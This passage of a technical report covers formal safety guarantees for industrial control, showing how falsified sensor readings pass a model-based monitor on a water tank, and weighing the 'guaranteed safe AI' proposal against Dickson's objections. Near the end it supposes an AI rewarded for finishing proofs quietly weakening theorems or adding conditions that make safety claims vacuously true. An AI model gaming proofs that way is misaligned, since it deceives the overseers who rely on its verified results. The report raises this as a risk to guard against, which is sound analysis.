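No threshold helps against an attacker who can choose the readings freely, because the monitor relies on the same readings as the controller. A monitor in the style of ModelPlex would compare readings with the model. While the tank fills, the level rises by 1.5 to 2.5 cm per step, so readings taken n steps apart should differ by between 1.5n − 2 and 2.5n + 2 cm. A frozen reading fails this check after two steps. But if the level and the reading both start at 50 cm, the attacker can report a rise of 1.5 cm per step while the level actually rises by 2 cm. After 26 steps, the reading is 89 cm and the water is at 102 cm. Every reading passes because the model allows for a small leak, and the false readings are consistent with one. The original controller, which drains at 90 cm, is still filling the tank when it overflows, and the backup never takes over.

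An independent sensor avoids this circularity. Suppose a float switch trips at 95 cm, give or take 1 cm, and is wired to force the valves to drain. If it has not tripped, the level is at most 96 cm, and one filling step brings it to at most 98.5 cm. This bound holds for any reading and any controller program, so it covers rewritten logic as well as false data. The switch must be wired directly to the valves. If it is wired to an input of the main controller, an intruder can rewrite the program to ignore it, much as the intruders in 2026 disabled shutdown logic.

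The guarantee now depends on the float moving freely, the drain working, and nobody tampering with the switch on site. Staff can test all of these without understanding the neural network. The approach is harder to apply to a car, because no cheap switch detects when the car has left its lane, or to an aircraft, because an aircraft has no safe state as simple as an empty tank.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

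Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance from individual plants to powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components: a world model of how the AI's actions affect the outside world, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm. In this report's notation, the world model consists of the plant equations with their disturbances and attacks, and the specification is the set of safe states S. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop these methods and try them in areas such as energy networks.

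Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols and can give strong guarantees only about a model. In Dickson's view, the threats that worry people most, such as an AI that helps to design a pathogen, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail. Dickson also argued that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough, and that a proof about a physical deployment can't be checked from a distance like a proof in mathematics, because somebody has to inspect the site to see whether it matches the description.

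A safety proof doesn't need an accurate model, only one that allows everything the real plant can do, so the first part of this argument goes too far. The tank's proof, for example, still holds when the drain has lost most of its capacity and nobody has measured the starting levels exactly. But someone has to specify a set of disturbances wide enough to include what can really happen and narrow enough for the proof to succeed. Engineers can do this for a tank, and with more effort for a car on a marked road. Nobody knows how to do it for the effects of a new molecule on the human body, let alone for everything a general-purpose AI might cause.

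The water attacks support Dickson's point about inspection. The intruders changed programs that the operators believed they knew, and some may have entered through modems missing from the network plans. A proof written before July could have described the well-understood physics of the pumps and tanks correctly but been wrong about the programs and network at the site.

Since that exchange, AI systems have begun to write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. This could remove much of the work of writing safety proofs like the one for the antibiotic device, and of revising specifications like the traffic detector's rules. The user doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small checking program verifies every step. With less work per proof, engineers could also repeat the analysis whenever a utility replaces a pump. They could calculate how far each assumption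 can be violated before the guarantee fails, which would show them which quantities to measure most carefully.

A proof checker doesn't check whether a theorem's assumptions are true of the real plant. It will accept a valid proof that assumes a tank never leaks, even if the real tank does. An AI rewarded for finishing proofs could also make a theorem easier to prove by quietly making its assumptions more restrictive, or by adding a test that no run can pass, which makes every safety statement vacuously true. People would have to read each theorem's statement closely, even if they never read its proof.

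AI could also help with the modelling by fitting equations to a plant's logs, suggesting disturbances that the engineers left out, and designing experiments to tell rival models apart. Dickson doubted that AI would improve such models enough in time to matter, and AI's progress in mathematics is only weak evidence against that view. In mathematics, an AI can try thousands of ideas and keep those that work, because a proof can be checked in seconds at almost no cost. Checking a model of a treatment plant requires measurements at the plant, some of them under conditions that operators try hard to avoid.
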